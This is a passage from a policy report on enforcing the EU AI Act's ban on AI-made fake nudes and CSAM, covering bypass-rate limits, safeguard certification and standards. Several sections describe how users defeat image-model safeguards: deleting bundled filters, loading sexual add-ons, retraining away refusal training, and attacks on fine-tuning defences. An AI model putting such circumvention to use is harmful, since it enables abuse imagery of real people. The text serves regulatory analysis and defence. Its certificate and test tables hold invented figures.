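A regulator could combine the stronger parts of these positions by applying the example service's ceilings for casual attempts and its repair deadlines to every provider, regardless of size. The ceilings cover easy bypasses, and the deadlines cover difficult ones.

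The regulator could set stricter limits for larger services. If the example service grew to 100,000 prohibited requests a day, a rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean 100 prohibited pictures a day. The regulator could require the rate to fall in proportion, to 1 in 10,000 for NCII, keeping the expected number at about ten. This would make growth more expensive, but a large provider can spread the cost of a better filter over more customers.

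The regulator could review the ceilings every year. If two competing services had shown an NCII bypass rate below 1 in 5,000 without refusing too many legitimate requests, 1 in 5,000 could become the new ceiling 12 months later. The delay would give other providers time to meet it.

The regulator might have to begin by allowing filters to wrongly refuse 1 in 200 ordinary legitimate requests instead of 1 in 2,000, accepting about 50,000 wrongful refusals a day until filters improve. It should keep the separate limit of 1 in 50 for swimwear, medical pictures and art, because refusals in these categories repeatedly affect the same people, who may depend on such images for their work or health.

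Before any provider takes the test, the regulator should publish its reasons for the bypass rates it accepts and consult victims, artists and providers. It should also publish the expected number of prohibited pictures next to each rate, because most people would find a figure of 3,650 pictures a year easier to judge than a bypass rate of 1 in 1,000.

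## Models whose safeguards users can remove

The provider of the example service can promise low bypass rates and quick repairs because it runs the model on its own servers. If it also releases an open-weight version, users can delete the output classifier that comes with the download and undo the refusal training by training the model further. If the provider discovers a serious weakness a month later, it cannot recall the downloaded copies.

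The provider then cannot meet several parts of the requirement. It cannot suspend a home user who leaves a computer running overnight to make thousands of attempts. It can still publish a corrected version within 72 hours, but anyone who wants to make prohibited pictures will keep the old one. The AI Act defines a recall as a measure to get a system back from deployers, take it out of service or disable it, and the provider can do none of these to a file on a stranger's computer.

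### How widely altered models circulate

*Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) reports over 3 million monthly downloads from Hugging Face for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 1.1 million for Flux.1-Dev, both open-weight image models. Many users then load add-ons, small files that teach a model a new face, style or subject.

The study found almost 35,000 downloadable model variants made to depict identifiable people. Most were on the sharing site Civitai, and users had downloaded the variants almost 15 million times since November 2022. Of the variants, 96% depicted women, and the subjects ranged from celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. The researchers worked from the files' descriptions and, for ethical reasons, generated no pictures, so these figures count variants and downloads, not fake nudes. Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, but people who had already downloaded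 the files could keep using them.

Other add-ons supply sexual content without depicting anyone in particular. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) lists the 30 most popular add-ons on Civitai. The most popular, which adjusts the level of detail in a picture, had 480,344 downloads. Several others were sexual, including one for a sexual pose (179,537 downloads) and one for exposing breasts (150,484). Someone who edits a photograph needs only this kind of add-on, because the photograph already supplies the likeness.

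Some nudification websites also use open-weight models. The ten sites that Mantzarlis and Shultz tested had 6.3 million visits from the EU in October 2026, and at least two of them sent photographs to a model labelled as Qwen, Alibaba's open-weight model. Stan reports that the watchdog AI Forensics found moderation in only 3% of cases on Hugging Face. The 3% must come from a larger group than the nine leading tools that AI Forensics asked to undress a woman.

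### What counts as a significant modification

The ban covers a general-purpose system only if users can get the prohibited output "without requiring significant technical modification". The Act doesn't define this phrase. Its definition of "substantial modification" is little help because it refers mainly to the requirements for high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring.

A regulator could measure significance by the cost of a change, the time it takes, the skill it needs, or whether someone has already made a version others can use. The table gives rough estimates for a model that runs on a good home computer.

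| Measure | Switching off a bundled filter | Loading a shared add-on | Retraining on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Nothing | Usually nothing | From a few euros to thousands |
| Time | Minutes | Minutes | From under an hour to weeks |
| Skill | Following instructions | Following instructions | From following instructions to expert knowledge |
| Ready-made version | Often available | Always available | Available once somebody shares the result |

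Retraining may not always count as a significant modification, because the effort it takes varies widely. According to *Deepfakes on Demand*, making an add-on that lets a model depict a particular person can take as little as 15 minutes on a consumer-grade computer. Retraining a model to produce a whole category of pictures that its publisher removed from the training data would probably take much longer.

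Every measure has drawbacks. Computing gets cheaper, so a change that is expensive at launch may be cheap two years later. Time depends on who does the work, and skill is hard to grade, especially when a simple program can replace it. Whether a ready-made version exists is easiest to check, because testers can search the sites where people share such files. However, a lawful model could then become prohibited within days because a stranger uploaded an add-on.

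A regulator could avoid this by judging a model by what was available or foreseeable on its release date, because the Act defines "placing on the market" as making a system available in the EU for the first time. If users made sexual add-ons for the previous version within weeks, the publisher should expect them to do so again. Add-ons that nobody could have foreseen would still count under the duty to correct misuse and when the regulator judges the publisher's next release.

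The regulator could combine the measures in one test. A modification would be insignificant if a person with no training in machine learning could complete it within an hour, for less than €20, using free tools and public instructions. Testers could give the instructions to 20 such people and treat the modification as insignificant if at least five succeeded. Switching off a filter or loading an add-on would nearly always be insignificant, while retraining would be insignificant only if public tools had made it almost automatic. As with machine guards, the test would measure the effort of copying a method rather than inventing it.

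An add-on can unlock an ability the model already has or supply a new one. Under the article, the prohibited output must result from the system's own "design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functionalities". This suggests that an add-on should count against the publisher only if it unlocks something already in the model. Testers can roughly tell which kind an add-on is by loading it into a comparison model trained on almost no nudity. If it works equally well there, the ability came mostly from the add-on. The harm to the victim is the same either way, but without the distinction a publisher would be responsible for nearly everything that strangers build on its model.

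A model that fails this test is still lawful if its safeguards are reasonable and adequate. Safeguards must account for foreseeable circumvention, so a filter that any user can delete in minutes is not adequate. The publisher needs to build safeguards into the model.

### How well built-in safeguards survive

The most promising evidence comes from text models. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) filtered material about dangerous biology out of the training data, then tried to restore the knowledge by retraining the models. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens (fragments of words), roughly the length of 2,000 novels. In all but one of the attacks, they were more resistant than models protected by other methods. Combining filtering with training that disrupts a model's internal handling of dangerous topics gave stronger protection still.

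The filtered models also kept their protection when the researchers retrained them for harmless purposes. Such retraining can accidentally destroy other safeguards, for instance when a company adapts a model to its own product photographs.

The protection withstood retraining on 300 million tokens, but retraining a model with 7 billion parameters on that much text would take less than a day on one rented data-centre chip and cost well under €100. The protection may last longer, since the researchers did not find the point at which it fails. Even so, an attacker with a few thousand euros could retrain the model on far more text than they did.

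Filtering may also work less well for pictures. Dangerous biology consists largely of specialised facts that a model cannot easily work out from its other training, whereas nudity is closely related to things an image model must know anyway, such as skin, posture and body shape. In the experiment with children wearing glasses, after an image model's training data was filtered, it took only a few more attempts to produce the stand-in picture, without any retraining. For CSAM, a publisher would probably do better to remove all nudity from the training data than only abuse images, since a model can combine concepts it has learned separately.

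Other researchers have tried to make the finished model resist tampering. Some train it so that later retraining has little effect, and others so that it stops working properly when someone tries to retrain it for harmful purposes. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) notes that these defences assume an attacker has to teach the model something harmful. If the model already has the knowledge, the attacker may be able to draw it out without retraining. The study found that the defences made language models safer in general but left the harmful knowledge in place. It proposes adding one of the attacks that need no retraining to the safety training, which reduced the success of both that attack and retraining.

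A regulator should therefore test open-weight models with and without retraining, as the study recommends, because a model that withstands a week of retraining is not well protected if somebody can restore the prohibited output in ten minutes without retraining it.

### Who is responsible after a change

The ban covers open-source systems. Article 2(12), as reproduced by Osborne Clarke, exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences from most of the Act, unless they fall under Article 5. But the ban applies only to systems, so a publisher can argue that it released only a model. The Act's original recitals treat a model as a component that needs further parts, such as a user interface, to become a system. A download that includes the software for running the model looks much more like a system than a file of parameters alone. Regulators should decide early when a released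 model counts as a system, because otherwise publishers could avoid the ban by leaving out the interface.

Suppose company A publishes an image editor, a hobbyist makes an add-on that restores its ability to generate nudity, and company B combines the two in a nudification website. B is the provider of the website because it puts a system into service under its own name. The website's intended purpose is prohibited, so B cannot use the quality of A's safeguards as a defence.

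A hobbyist who shares an add-on for fun may fall outside the ban, even if thousands of people download it. An add-on is not a complete system, and the Act covers supply only "in the course of a commercial activity", whether paid or free.

The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models don't close this gap. According to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, the guidelines treat a company that modifies such a model as the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly alters its generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and the company's duties then cover only the modification. The main indicator of such a change is whether the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, as CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* explains.

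This threshold would miss almost every harmful add-on. If the original training used 500 billion tokens, retraining the same model on 300 million would use 0.06% of the original computing power, less than one five-hundredth of the threshold. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, notes that changes requiring little computing power can substantially alter a model's behaviour and risks, and that the threshold is only indicative. The guidelines also concern the duties of model providers, not the ban in Article 5, so staying below the threshold would not exempt B from the ban.

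A's position is less clear. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) observes that the Act does not address who must comply when someone modifies a general-purpose model. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann wanted responsibility to pass to whoever removes the safeguards, with the new system falling under Article 5, but the final text of the ban contains no such transfer. The better reading seems to be that each company answers for what it released, so A's liability depends on whether its own safeguards were adequate, regardless of B's offence.

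### The case for and against an exemption

Developers of open-weight models have good reason to worry about the ban, because they cannot monitor their users but risk the same fines as companies that can. If lawyers advise them not to publish, the public loses free software that lets researchers inspect how a model works and lets users keep private data on their own computers. For example, a clinic could use an open model to edit a picture of a patient's scar without sending it to anyone. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann therefore asked lawmakers to consider additional protection for open-source providers that take reasonable precautions.

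Shultz and colleagues, by contrast, want the rules to cover the misuse of open-weight models. Operators of nudification sites are often offshore and can reopen under another name, whereas the companies that publish the underlying models are usually large, well known and easy to find. An exemption would remove the law's influence over the companies it can most easily reach. It would also give hosted services an incentive to publish their models to avoid the cost of monitoring.

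How much an exemption would help nudification sites depends on how many of them use open-weight models. Two of ten is a minimum, because the other sites may use such models without naming them. Most sites plausibly use open weights, since a company that hosts its own model can cut off a customer, but the published figures don't prove it. Stricter rules for new models would not affect the old ones already on people's computers, so they would mainly stop future fake nudes from becoming more convincing.

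A full exemption seems hard to justify when publishers can filter training data and test their models before release. But a publisher that has done both should not be liable just because an expert later spent two weeks undoing its work. A company could also publish a general image model but offer the function for editing photographs of people only through its own servers, where it can monitor use.

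### What a certificate could cover

A certificate for an open-weight model can cover only a particular file and the changes to it that testers tried. Testers can identify the file by its digital fingerprint. The hypothetical results below are for two models, tested with volunteers' photographs under the casual NCII limit. The first three rows show how many prohibited pictures each model produced in 10,000 attempts, and the pass rule allows up to three.

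| Condition | Model with a removable filter | Model also trained on filtered data |
|---|---|---|
| As downloaded | 2 | 1 |
| Filter switched off | 4,100 | 3 |
| Filter off, worst of 20 popular add-ons | 6,300 | 900 |
| Expert effort to restore the ability by retraining | 1 hour, €5 | 30 hours, €400 |

The model with only a removable filter passes as downloaded but should not get a certificate, because switching off the filter is not a significant modification. The other model passes even with its filter off. With the worst add-on it produces 900 prohibited pictures, but if the comparison model produces 850 with the same add-on, most of the ability came from the add-on. The regulator could then certify the model, as long as the certificate includes the figure of 900. A regulator that held the publisher responsible for every popular add-on would have to refuse this model a certificate, and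 would probably have to refuse every capable open-weight image editor.

The certificate should state the date, the add-ons tested, and the time and money the experts spent on retraining. It cannot include a limit for persistent users or a promise to repair copies people have already downloaded. In place of the repair deadlines, the publisher could agree to release a corrected version, warn the companies known to use the old one, and ask sharing sites to remove harmful add-ons. The European Parliament and Council allow for such differences in recital 12.

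A company that builds an online service on the certified model would still need a separate test, because it may have removed a safeguard or retrained the model. Its service should meet the same limits as any other hosted service, since the company can monitor accounts and repair the service.

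## Standards, conformity assessment and who certifies

Anyone could issue a safeguard certificate today, but no authority would have to accept it. Conformity assessment is the procedure that shows whether a product meets its legal requirements, carried out by its maker or an outside body. In the amended AI Act, as reproduced by Osborne Clarke, Article 3(20) defines the term only for high-risk AI systems. The ban on fake nudes and CSAM is in a different chapter from the rules for those systems. A provider therefore has no official procedure for showing that its safeguards are adequate, and no notified body (an outside organisation that a member state has approved to assess products) has a mandate to check them.

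For most products, EU law turns vague requirements into precise tests through harmonised standards. A European standards body writes the standard at the Commission's request, and the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A manufacturer that follows it gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must assume that the product meets the requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise.

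Article 40 of the AI Act offers this presumption of conformity for high-risk systems and general-purpose models. Article 41 lets the Commission write "common specifications" with the same effect if standards arrive late or don't adequately address fundamental rights. Neither article covers the bans in Article 5. The Omnibus created the new ban and also rewrote part of Article 40, so the legislators could easily have closed this gap.

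A presumption of conformity would change the burden of proof less here than elsewhere, because an authority probably already has to show that the safeguards are lacking. Its main value would be predictability. A provider that met a bypass limit of 1 in 1,000 would know that an inspector could not simply decide afterwards that the limit should have been 1 in 5,000.

### Five ways to set a threshold

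The EU could fill the gap in several ways. The speeds below are estimates from how long similar work has taken.

| Route | Legal effect for the ban | Speed | Who writes the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission guidelines | Not binding on courts or companies | Months | The Commission |
| Code of practice | Evidence only, as the Act has no such code for Article 5 | About a year | Experts appointed by the Commission, after consulting companies and civil society |
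| New standardisation request | Evidence only, unless the law changes | Two to four years | Committees of the European standards bodies |
| Change in the law | Binding | From several months to several years | Parliament and Council, or the Commission if they delegate the task |
| Voluntary scheme | Evidence only | Months to years | Whoever runs the scheme |

Guidelines are the quickest official route, but they have tended to arrive late. The Commission published its first guidelines on prohibited practices on 4 February 2025, two days after the original bans took effect (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU Commission Issues Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Under EU AI Act*, 2025). Its draft guidelines on high-risk systems missed a February 2026 deadline and appeared on 19 May (Duball, *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, 2026).

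Non-binding guidelines can still restrict the body that writes them. In *Dansk Rørindustri*, a 2005 competition case, the EU's Court of Justice held that the Commission can breach principles such as equal treatment by departing from its own published rules without good reason. The AI Office is part of the Commission, so it would struggle to fine a provider that had met a limit in the guidelines. National authorities have more freedom. In *Expedia* (2012), the Court held that a Commission notice on minor competition agreements did not bind them. A provider could therefore satisfy the AI Office and still face a stricter national authority.

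#### What the code of practice asks of safeguards

Companies can sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models to help show that they meet the AI Act's duties for those models. The code's safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models, which may pose "systemic" risks. Before releasing such a model, a signatory must identify these risks, decide what level is acceptable and explain its reasoning in a report to the AI Office.

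The chapter calls for safeguards that are robust enough against attacks such as clever prompts or retraining, given how the company releases the model. Examples include data filtering, input and output filters, refusal training and gradual release. The company must test whether the safeguards work as planned, whether people could get around them and whether they are likely to weaken. Independent evaluators must normally test the model too.

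Someone inside the company must also be responsible for the result. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study of one of the chapter's commitments, distinguishes four roles: overseeing a risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. The people in these roles must have enough staff, money, information and computing power. At the example service, the head of image editing might own the risk of NCII, while someone who does not report to them checks the test results.

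The code sets out a sensible process but no bypass rate. Its four compulsory risks are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It mentions CSAM and NCII only as examples of other risks to consider. xAI, which makes Grok, signed the safety chapter in July 2025, a few months before the misuse that led to the ban. This is weak evidence against the code, which did not require xAI to treat sexualised images as a systemic risk, but it shows that the public can learn little from a signature about protection against fake nudes.

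A separate code for image safeguards could include a numerical criterion. Drafting of the existing code began in September 2024 and ended in July 2025, about two months after the legal deadline. The Act provides for codes of practice only on general-purpose models and on labelling AI-generated content, so a code for Article 5 would have no official status.

#### Changing the law or doing without it

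The Commission could request a standard for image safeguards under the EU's general standardisation law, even though meeting it would not create a presumption of conformity under Article 40. Laboratories would then at least use the same test. To add the presumption, Parliament and the Council would need to insert little more than a reference to Article 5(1a) in Articles 40 and 41.

Legislation can be quick when politicians want it. The ban became law about half a year after Spain proposed it. However, EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint position paper by digital rights groups, argues that legislators rushed the prohibitions and should have used the Act's existing review procedure in Article 112. Reopening the law for one technical clause could also give lobbyists a chance to weaken others.

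A voluntary scheme can start without anyone's permission. Insurers, app stores or business customers could require its certificate before the state does, and the law could give it official effect later. Under Article 42 of the EU AI Act, for example, a high-risk system with a cybersecurity certificate from a recognised EU scheme is presumed to meet the cybersecurity requirements that the certificate covers. But voluntary schemes attract companies that expect to pass, so nudification sites whose only safeguard is a consent box will not apply.

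### Where the AI standards stand

In May 2023, the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write AI standards on ten topics, including risk management, accuracy and cybersecurity, by the end of April 2025. They missed the deadline. On 19 October 2026, the Commission announced that the Official Journal had cited EN 18286:2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). The standard covers quality management for high-risk systems, meaning the procedures a company uses to design, check and correct its products. The citation came almost three and a half years after the request, and the standard contains no test for image safeguards.

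The committees' job was difficult because they usually work by consensus, and many of their members are volunteers or employees with other work. Existing international standards helped only partly, because they mostly concern how an organisation manages its own risks, while the AI Act also protects the people a system affects. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC let committees publish a standard after one successful vote instead of two and asked small groups to finish the most delayed drafts. These changes save months but give critics less time to object.

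Lawmakers then moved the deadlines for companies. The Commission first proposed that the high-risk duties begin 6 or 12 months after it confirmed that enough support was available, as Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* explains. The duties would have applied by 2 December 2027 at the latest for listed uses and by 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. The EU's data protection bodies warned against making protection depend too much on when standards arrive. Under the final law, the duties start on those two dates and no Commission decision is needed. EDRi objects that better guidance and funding could have solved the problem, and that companies now have a reason to release systems before the deadline.

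Companies with high-risk systems received more time because the standards for those systems were late. The ban on NCII and CSAM, which carries the Act's highest fines, got no such delay and took effect without a standard.

Cybersecurity standards have been somewhat quicker. The EU adopted the Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of connected products, in October 2024, and the first European standard to support it appeared on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. Even at that speed, a safeguard standard requested in January 2027 would appear in early 2029.

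### When makers may certify themselves

The three product sectors have different rules on who should check a product. The table leaves out minor exceptions and includes high-risk AI for comparison. The machinery rules are those adopted in 2023.

| Product | The maker may declare conformity itself | A notified body must take part | What triggers the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery | Most machines. Also certain listed machines, such as many saws and presses, if the maker fully applies harmonised standards | A short list that includes vehicle lifts and safety components with self-evolving machine learning. Also the other listed machines if the maker does not fully apply standards | The type of machine, then the use of standards |
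| Toys | Toys that follow harmonised standards covering all relevant safety requirements | Toys for which standards are missing or incomplete, or whose maker has not fully followed them | A gap in the standards or in their use |
| Medical devices | Most devices in Class I, the lowest risk class, such as walking frames | Classes IIa, IIb and III. For sterile, measuring and reusable surgical devices in Class I, the body checks only those aspects | The risk class, whether or not the maker follows standards |
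| High-risk AI | Most listed uses, such as hiring. Also biometric systems if the provider applies harmonised standards | Biometric systems without full use of standards | The use, then the use of standards |

The toy rule would work badly for image safeguards at first, because without a standard every provider would need a notified body, and none exists for Article 5. The medical rule fits better, because a regulator can sort services by risk before a standard exists. Under that rule, a service that edits uploaded photographs of people would need an outside test, while a tool that draws imaginary buildings could rely on its maker's declaration.

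The number of users should not be the main trigger for an outside test, because the service with the weakest safeguards may be small. A start-up with 5,000 customers and an editor that can replace clothing needs an outside test more than a large company whose tool only removes red eyes. The regulator could charge the start-up a lower fee for the same test.

### How PIP passed its audits

An outside check can fail even when the certifier visits regularly. In 1997, the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) hired TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, as the notified body for its silicone breast implants. PIP's official documents described an approved medical gel, but for years the company filled most of its implants with a cheaper gel it made from industrial silicone. French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, after about 300,000 women worldwide had received PIP implants.

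TÜV Rheinland made eight visits between 1998 and 2008, all announced in advance, according to the Court of Justice's judgment in *Schmitt* (2017). PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, admitted that employees hid the evidence before the auditors arrived. The auditors mainly assessed the quality system on paper and never examined the company's business records or had the implants tested.

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient whose implants had to be removed, argued that delivery notes and invoices would have shown PIP was not using the approved gel. The Court held that the rules of the time did not generally oblige a notified body to make surprise visits, examine devices or read business records. The notified body had to take all necessary steps only once it had evidence that a device might not comply. On this reading, TÜV Rheinland could have met its obligations under EU law even though it missed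 the fraud for a decade.

The EU now requires notified bodies to make unannounced visits to manufacturers of riskier medical devices at least once every five years and to test samples. This would have made PIP's deception harder, although a manufacturer could still change its gel quickly and go up to five years without an unannounced visit.

A certifier of image services can open ordinary accounts and test the real product without visiting the provider. It should also check the provider's computing records. If the example service claims to run an output classifier on every picture, those records should show about 10 million classifier runs a day. If they show only 2 million, the provider may have switched the classifier off for most customers to save money.

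### The press rule that nobody could use

In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had a different problem, with metal presses. Many presses have a curtain of light beams that stops the machine if a hand enters the danger zone. On some, the same curtain also starts the next stroke when the worker's hand leaves, so the worker doesn't have to press a button. This saves time, but a fault in the curtain could now start the press as well as fail to stop it.

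OSHA allowed this method in 1988 on condition that an independent organisation, recognised by OSHA, validated each safety system before use and again every year. By OSHA's account, no organisation ever came forward to do the work, so no employer could meet the rule's conditions.

The need to invest in expertise for a small market probably deterred potential validators, as did the risk of a lawsuit whenever a worker lost a hand. OSHA had set a demanding safety condition without first making sure that somebody was willing to check compliance.

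Mandatory certification of image safeguards could create a backlog if there are too few qualified testers. If 300 services each needed a test that took a specialist team six weeks, a team could test about eight services a year, and testing all 300 within a year would take 38 teams. The EU postponed deadlines under its medical device law partly because notified bodies could not process applications quickly enough.

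The code of practice for general-purpose models lets a signatory proceed without an outside evaluator if it looks early for a qualified one, for instance through a public call open for 20 working days, and nobody suitable is available. The signatory must take the added uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The exception keeps products on the market when evaluators are scarce, but a company could write a call that no serious evaluator would answer. A regulator should therefore publish a list of available evaluators and decide for itself whether the search has failed.

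### Paying and protecting the certifier

TÜV Rheinland was legally independent of PIP, but PIP chose and paid it. A certifier in that position knows it may lose the customer if its report is strict. Article 31 of the AI Act requires notified bodies for high-risk systems to be independent of the provider and its competitors, and bars them from consultancy that could compromise their judgement, but it does not stop the provider from choosing which body assesses it.

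There is good evidence that changing who pays auditors can help. In a field experiment published in 2013, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat on pollution audits at 473 industrial plants. Plants normally hired their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants then reduced their pollution. Because these changes were made together, the experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid.

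The regulator of image services could copy all of these measures. Each provider would pay a fee into a common fund, the regulator would choose the laboratory at random, and a second laboratory would repeat a tenth of the tests.

Strict independence rules could worsen the shortage of testers. Many people who know how to attack image filters make their living advising AI companies, and a complete ban on such work would exclude them. A narrower rule could bar a laboratory from testing any company that it, or anyone on the test team, has advised in the past three years. Testers might still go easy on a possible future client, which is another reason for the repeat tests.

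Deciding when certifiers should be liable involves a similar tension. Victims of PIP sued TÜV Rheinland for years. Germany's highest civil court rejected Schmitt's claim in 2017, while a Paris appeal court found the company negligent in 2021. Certifiers have less reason to be careful if they never have to pay for careless work. But no sensible laboratory will apply to be a certifier if it has to pay whenever a certified service makes a fake nude, because even a service that meets its limits will make some.

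A certifier should be liable for how it tests and reports. Victims should be able to sue a certifier that claims 10,000 attempts to bypass a safeguard but made only 1,000, but not one that tested properly and missed an unknown bypass that appeared a month later. Article 31 of the EU AI Act, as reproduced by Osborne Clarke, requires notified bodies to have liability insurance unless the member state accepts the liability or does the assessment itself. To help a market for safeguard testing develop, a state could accept part of the liability for the first few years, or set up a public laboratory if no private one applies.

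Certifiers also need to share what they learn. US inspectors found serious manufacturing faults at PIP in 2000, ten years before French regulators discovered the fraud, but the company kept its European certificate. Under Article 45 of the EU AI Act, notified bodies for high-risk AI must tell each other which certificates they have refused, suspended or withdrawn. A safeguard scheme needs the same rule, or a provider that fails in one country could apply in another without disclosing the failure.

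### Should standards bodies decide on rights?

The most serious objection to the standards route is that it is undemocratic. A limit of 1 in 1,000 determines how many people will have fake nudes made of them by a lawful service. Critics say private committees should not make this kind of decision, because nobody elected them and companies can afford to send more experts than victims' groups can. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found in 2025 that more than half the members of the European committee on AI standards represented companies or consultancies.

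EU courts have not settled the issue, but several rulings of the Court of Justice bear on it:

- In *Meroni* (1958), the Court held that European institutions may give outside bodies clearly defined executive powers but not wide discretion over policy. The case did not concern product standards. Critics argue that a committee that decides how much abuse is acceptable would have the kind of discretion the Court had in mind.
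- *Fra.bo* (2012) involved a German association that certified copper pipe fittings. Because a product without its certificate was very hard to sell, the Court applied the EU's rules on free movement of goods to the association, although it was private.
- In *James Elliott* (2016), a dispute about building stone in Ireland, the Court held that a harmonised standard is part of EU law and that it can interpret one.
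- In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), two non-profit groups won access to four harmonised standards, mostly for toys. The Commission had refused because of copyright. The Court found an overriding public interest in letting people read standards that have legal effects.

Together, the last three rulings weaken the idea that standards and certificates are a purely private matter. The Court could interpret a safeguard standard that carries a presumption of conformity, and victims should be able to read that standard for free.

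Defenders of the system reply that companies may ignore a standard and prove compliance in another way. The Commission can refuse to cite a weak standard, and governments and Parliament can object to it. Under Articles 40 and 41, the Commission must also consult the AI Act's Advisory Forum before it requests standards or writes common specifications. In November 2026, the forum elected one co-chair from a civil liberties group and one from an AI company (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Defenders can also point out that toy standards have always involved value judgements, since a stricter pulling test would save some children from choking.

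These replies are only partly convincing. A small company that ignores the standard must pay for its own proof of compliance and hope that an inspector accepts it, so following the standard is less voluntary than it sounds. EDRi complains that the Commission did not make proper use of the Advisory Forum when it prepared the Omnibus. The process is also hard to follow from outside. On 27 November 2026, the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more openness in the development of AI standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

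The toy comparison is the defenders' best argument, but it also suggests a way to divide the work. Engineers know better than politicians how to test whether a teddy bear's eye will come off, and red-teamers know better how to attack a filter, but neither group has special knowledge of how many victims are acceptable. Standards committees could therefore write the attacker budgets, sampling rules and statistical methods, while a public authority sets the permitted failure rates.

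The division would be imperfect, because a committee that told graders to ignore doubtful pictures could halve a service's measured bypass rate without changing the official limit. The public authority should therefore also approve the grading rules.

The Commission could put provisional limits in its guidelines in 2027 and request a standard only for the test method. Parliament and the Council could add the presumption after laboratories had used the method for a year or two and knew whether their results were similar.

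### A certificate for the example service

Until then, a certificate would be useful mainly as evidence. The draft below uses invented results. It assumes that the regulator has temporarily allowed the service to refuse 1 in 200 ordinary legitimate requests, and that the laboratory had no legal authorisation to generate CSAM.

The tests covered version 4.2 of the service through its website, its phone app and its API for other companies' software, under every safety setting that customers can choose. Testing took place from 1 to 26 March 2027.

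The regulator chose the laboratory at random and paid it from the common fund. Neither the laboratory nor its testers had advised the provider in the previous three years.

**Earlier tests.** The service failed in January 2027, with 9 NCII failures in 10,000 casual attempts. The provider then replaced its prompt classifier.

**Results.**

| Requirement | Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| NCII, casual users: at most 1 in 1,000 attempts succeeds | 2 failures in 10,000 attempts with photographs of 2,000 volunteers | Established |
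| NCII, persistent users: at most 1 in 20 succeeds | 1 success among 200 simulated users | Established |
| NCII, expert users: detection within 24 hours, repair within 72 hours of detection | Experts found a general bypass after 6 hours. The provider detected them after 9 hours and closed the method 50 hours later | Established for this method |
| CSAM, casual users: at most 1 in 10,000 attempts succeeds | No direct test. With the generator disconnected, none of 40,000 requests passed the prompt classifier | Established only for single requests like those in the test |
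| CSAM, persistent and expert users | No test | Not established |
| Ordinary legitimate requests: at most 1 in 200 refused | 310 refusals in 100,000 requests | Established |
| Legitimate requests close to the limit: at most 1 in 50 refused | 22 refusals in 2,000 requests | Established |

The grading procedure finds an estimated 90% of prohibited pictures. Correcting for the pictures it misses gives a 95% upper limit of 0.07% on the casual NCII rate.

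If 0.07% of 9,000 daily NCII requests succeeded, the system would produce about six prohibited pictures a day. The number could be much higher if somebody published a new bypass.

**Not covered.** Downloadable versions of the model, services that other companies build on it, and any version other than 4.2.

The provider declares that customers receive the service the laboratory tested, and it remains responsible for obeying the ban. The laboratory is liable for careless or false reporting.

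**Validity.** Until the date shown, unless a major change or a confirmed general bypass ends it sooner.

The provider's declaration is based partly on Article 47, which requires the provider of a high-risk system to sign a declaration of conformity, keep it for ten years and take responsibility for compliance. The declaration would make a PIP-style substitution easier to punish, because the provider would have lied in a signed document as well as evaded a test.

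The regulator should publish the whole certificate and not let the provider replace it with a logo. The CE mark on toys and machines shows only that the maker claims to meet the relevant EU requirements. A similar badge on the example service would leave out the two CSAM rows, which a parent would most want to read. The AI Act's definition of CE marking also doesn't extend to the Article 5 ban, so a provider should not use that mark to advertise its safeguards.

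In an investigation, the AI Office could accept the NCII results and focus on the CSAM requirements that the laboratory could not test. It could also repeat a few hundred attempts from new accounts. If 20 of 500 attempts succeeded, the certificate would offer the provider little protection, and the Office would have good reason to ask whether customers were still using version 4.2.

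## Monitoring after release and enforcement before a standard exists

The certificate for version 4.2 of the example service starts to become less reliable as soon as the laboratory signs it, because the provider will release version 4.3, add functions and retrain its filters, while users keep looking for gaps in the safeguards. The regulator therefore has to decide in advance which events should end the certificate or require a new test.

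### Which changes need a new test

Repeating the full test after every change would make people less safe. A provider may adjust a prompt classifier several times a week, often to close a bypass, and a six-week test before each adjustment would leave the bypass open. But fifty minor updates can together turn a certified service into a very different one.

The FDA has had the same problem with medical devices that contain AI. Under a US law passed at the end of 2022, a manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its application for a new device. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, sets out how it will test each change and what result each must reach, and assesses the risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again, as long as it follows the plan and the device keeps its intended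 use. Other significant changes need a new application.

A similar plan for the example service might look like this:

| Change | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| A filter gets new training examples or a stricter threshold | The provider runs a fixed test set, records the result and releases the change |
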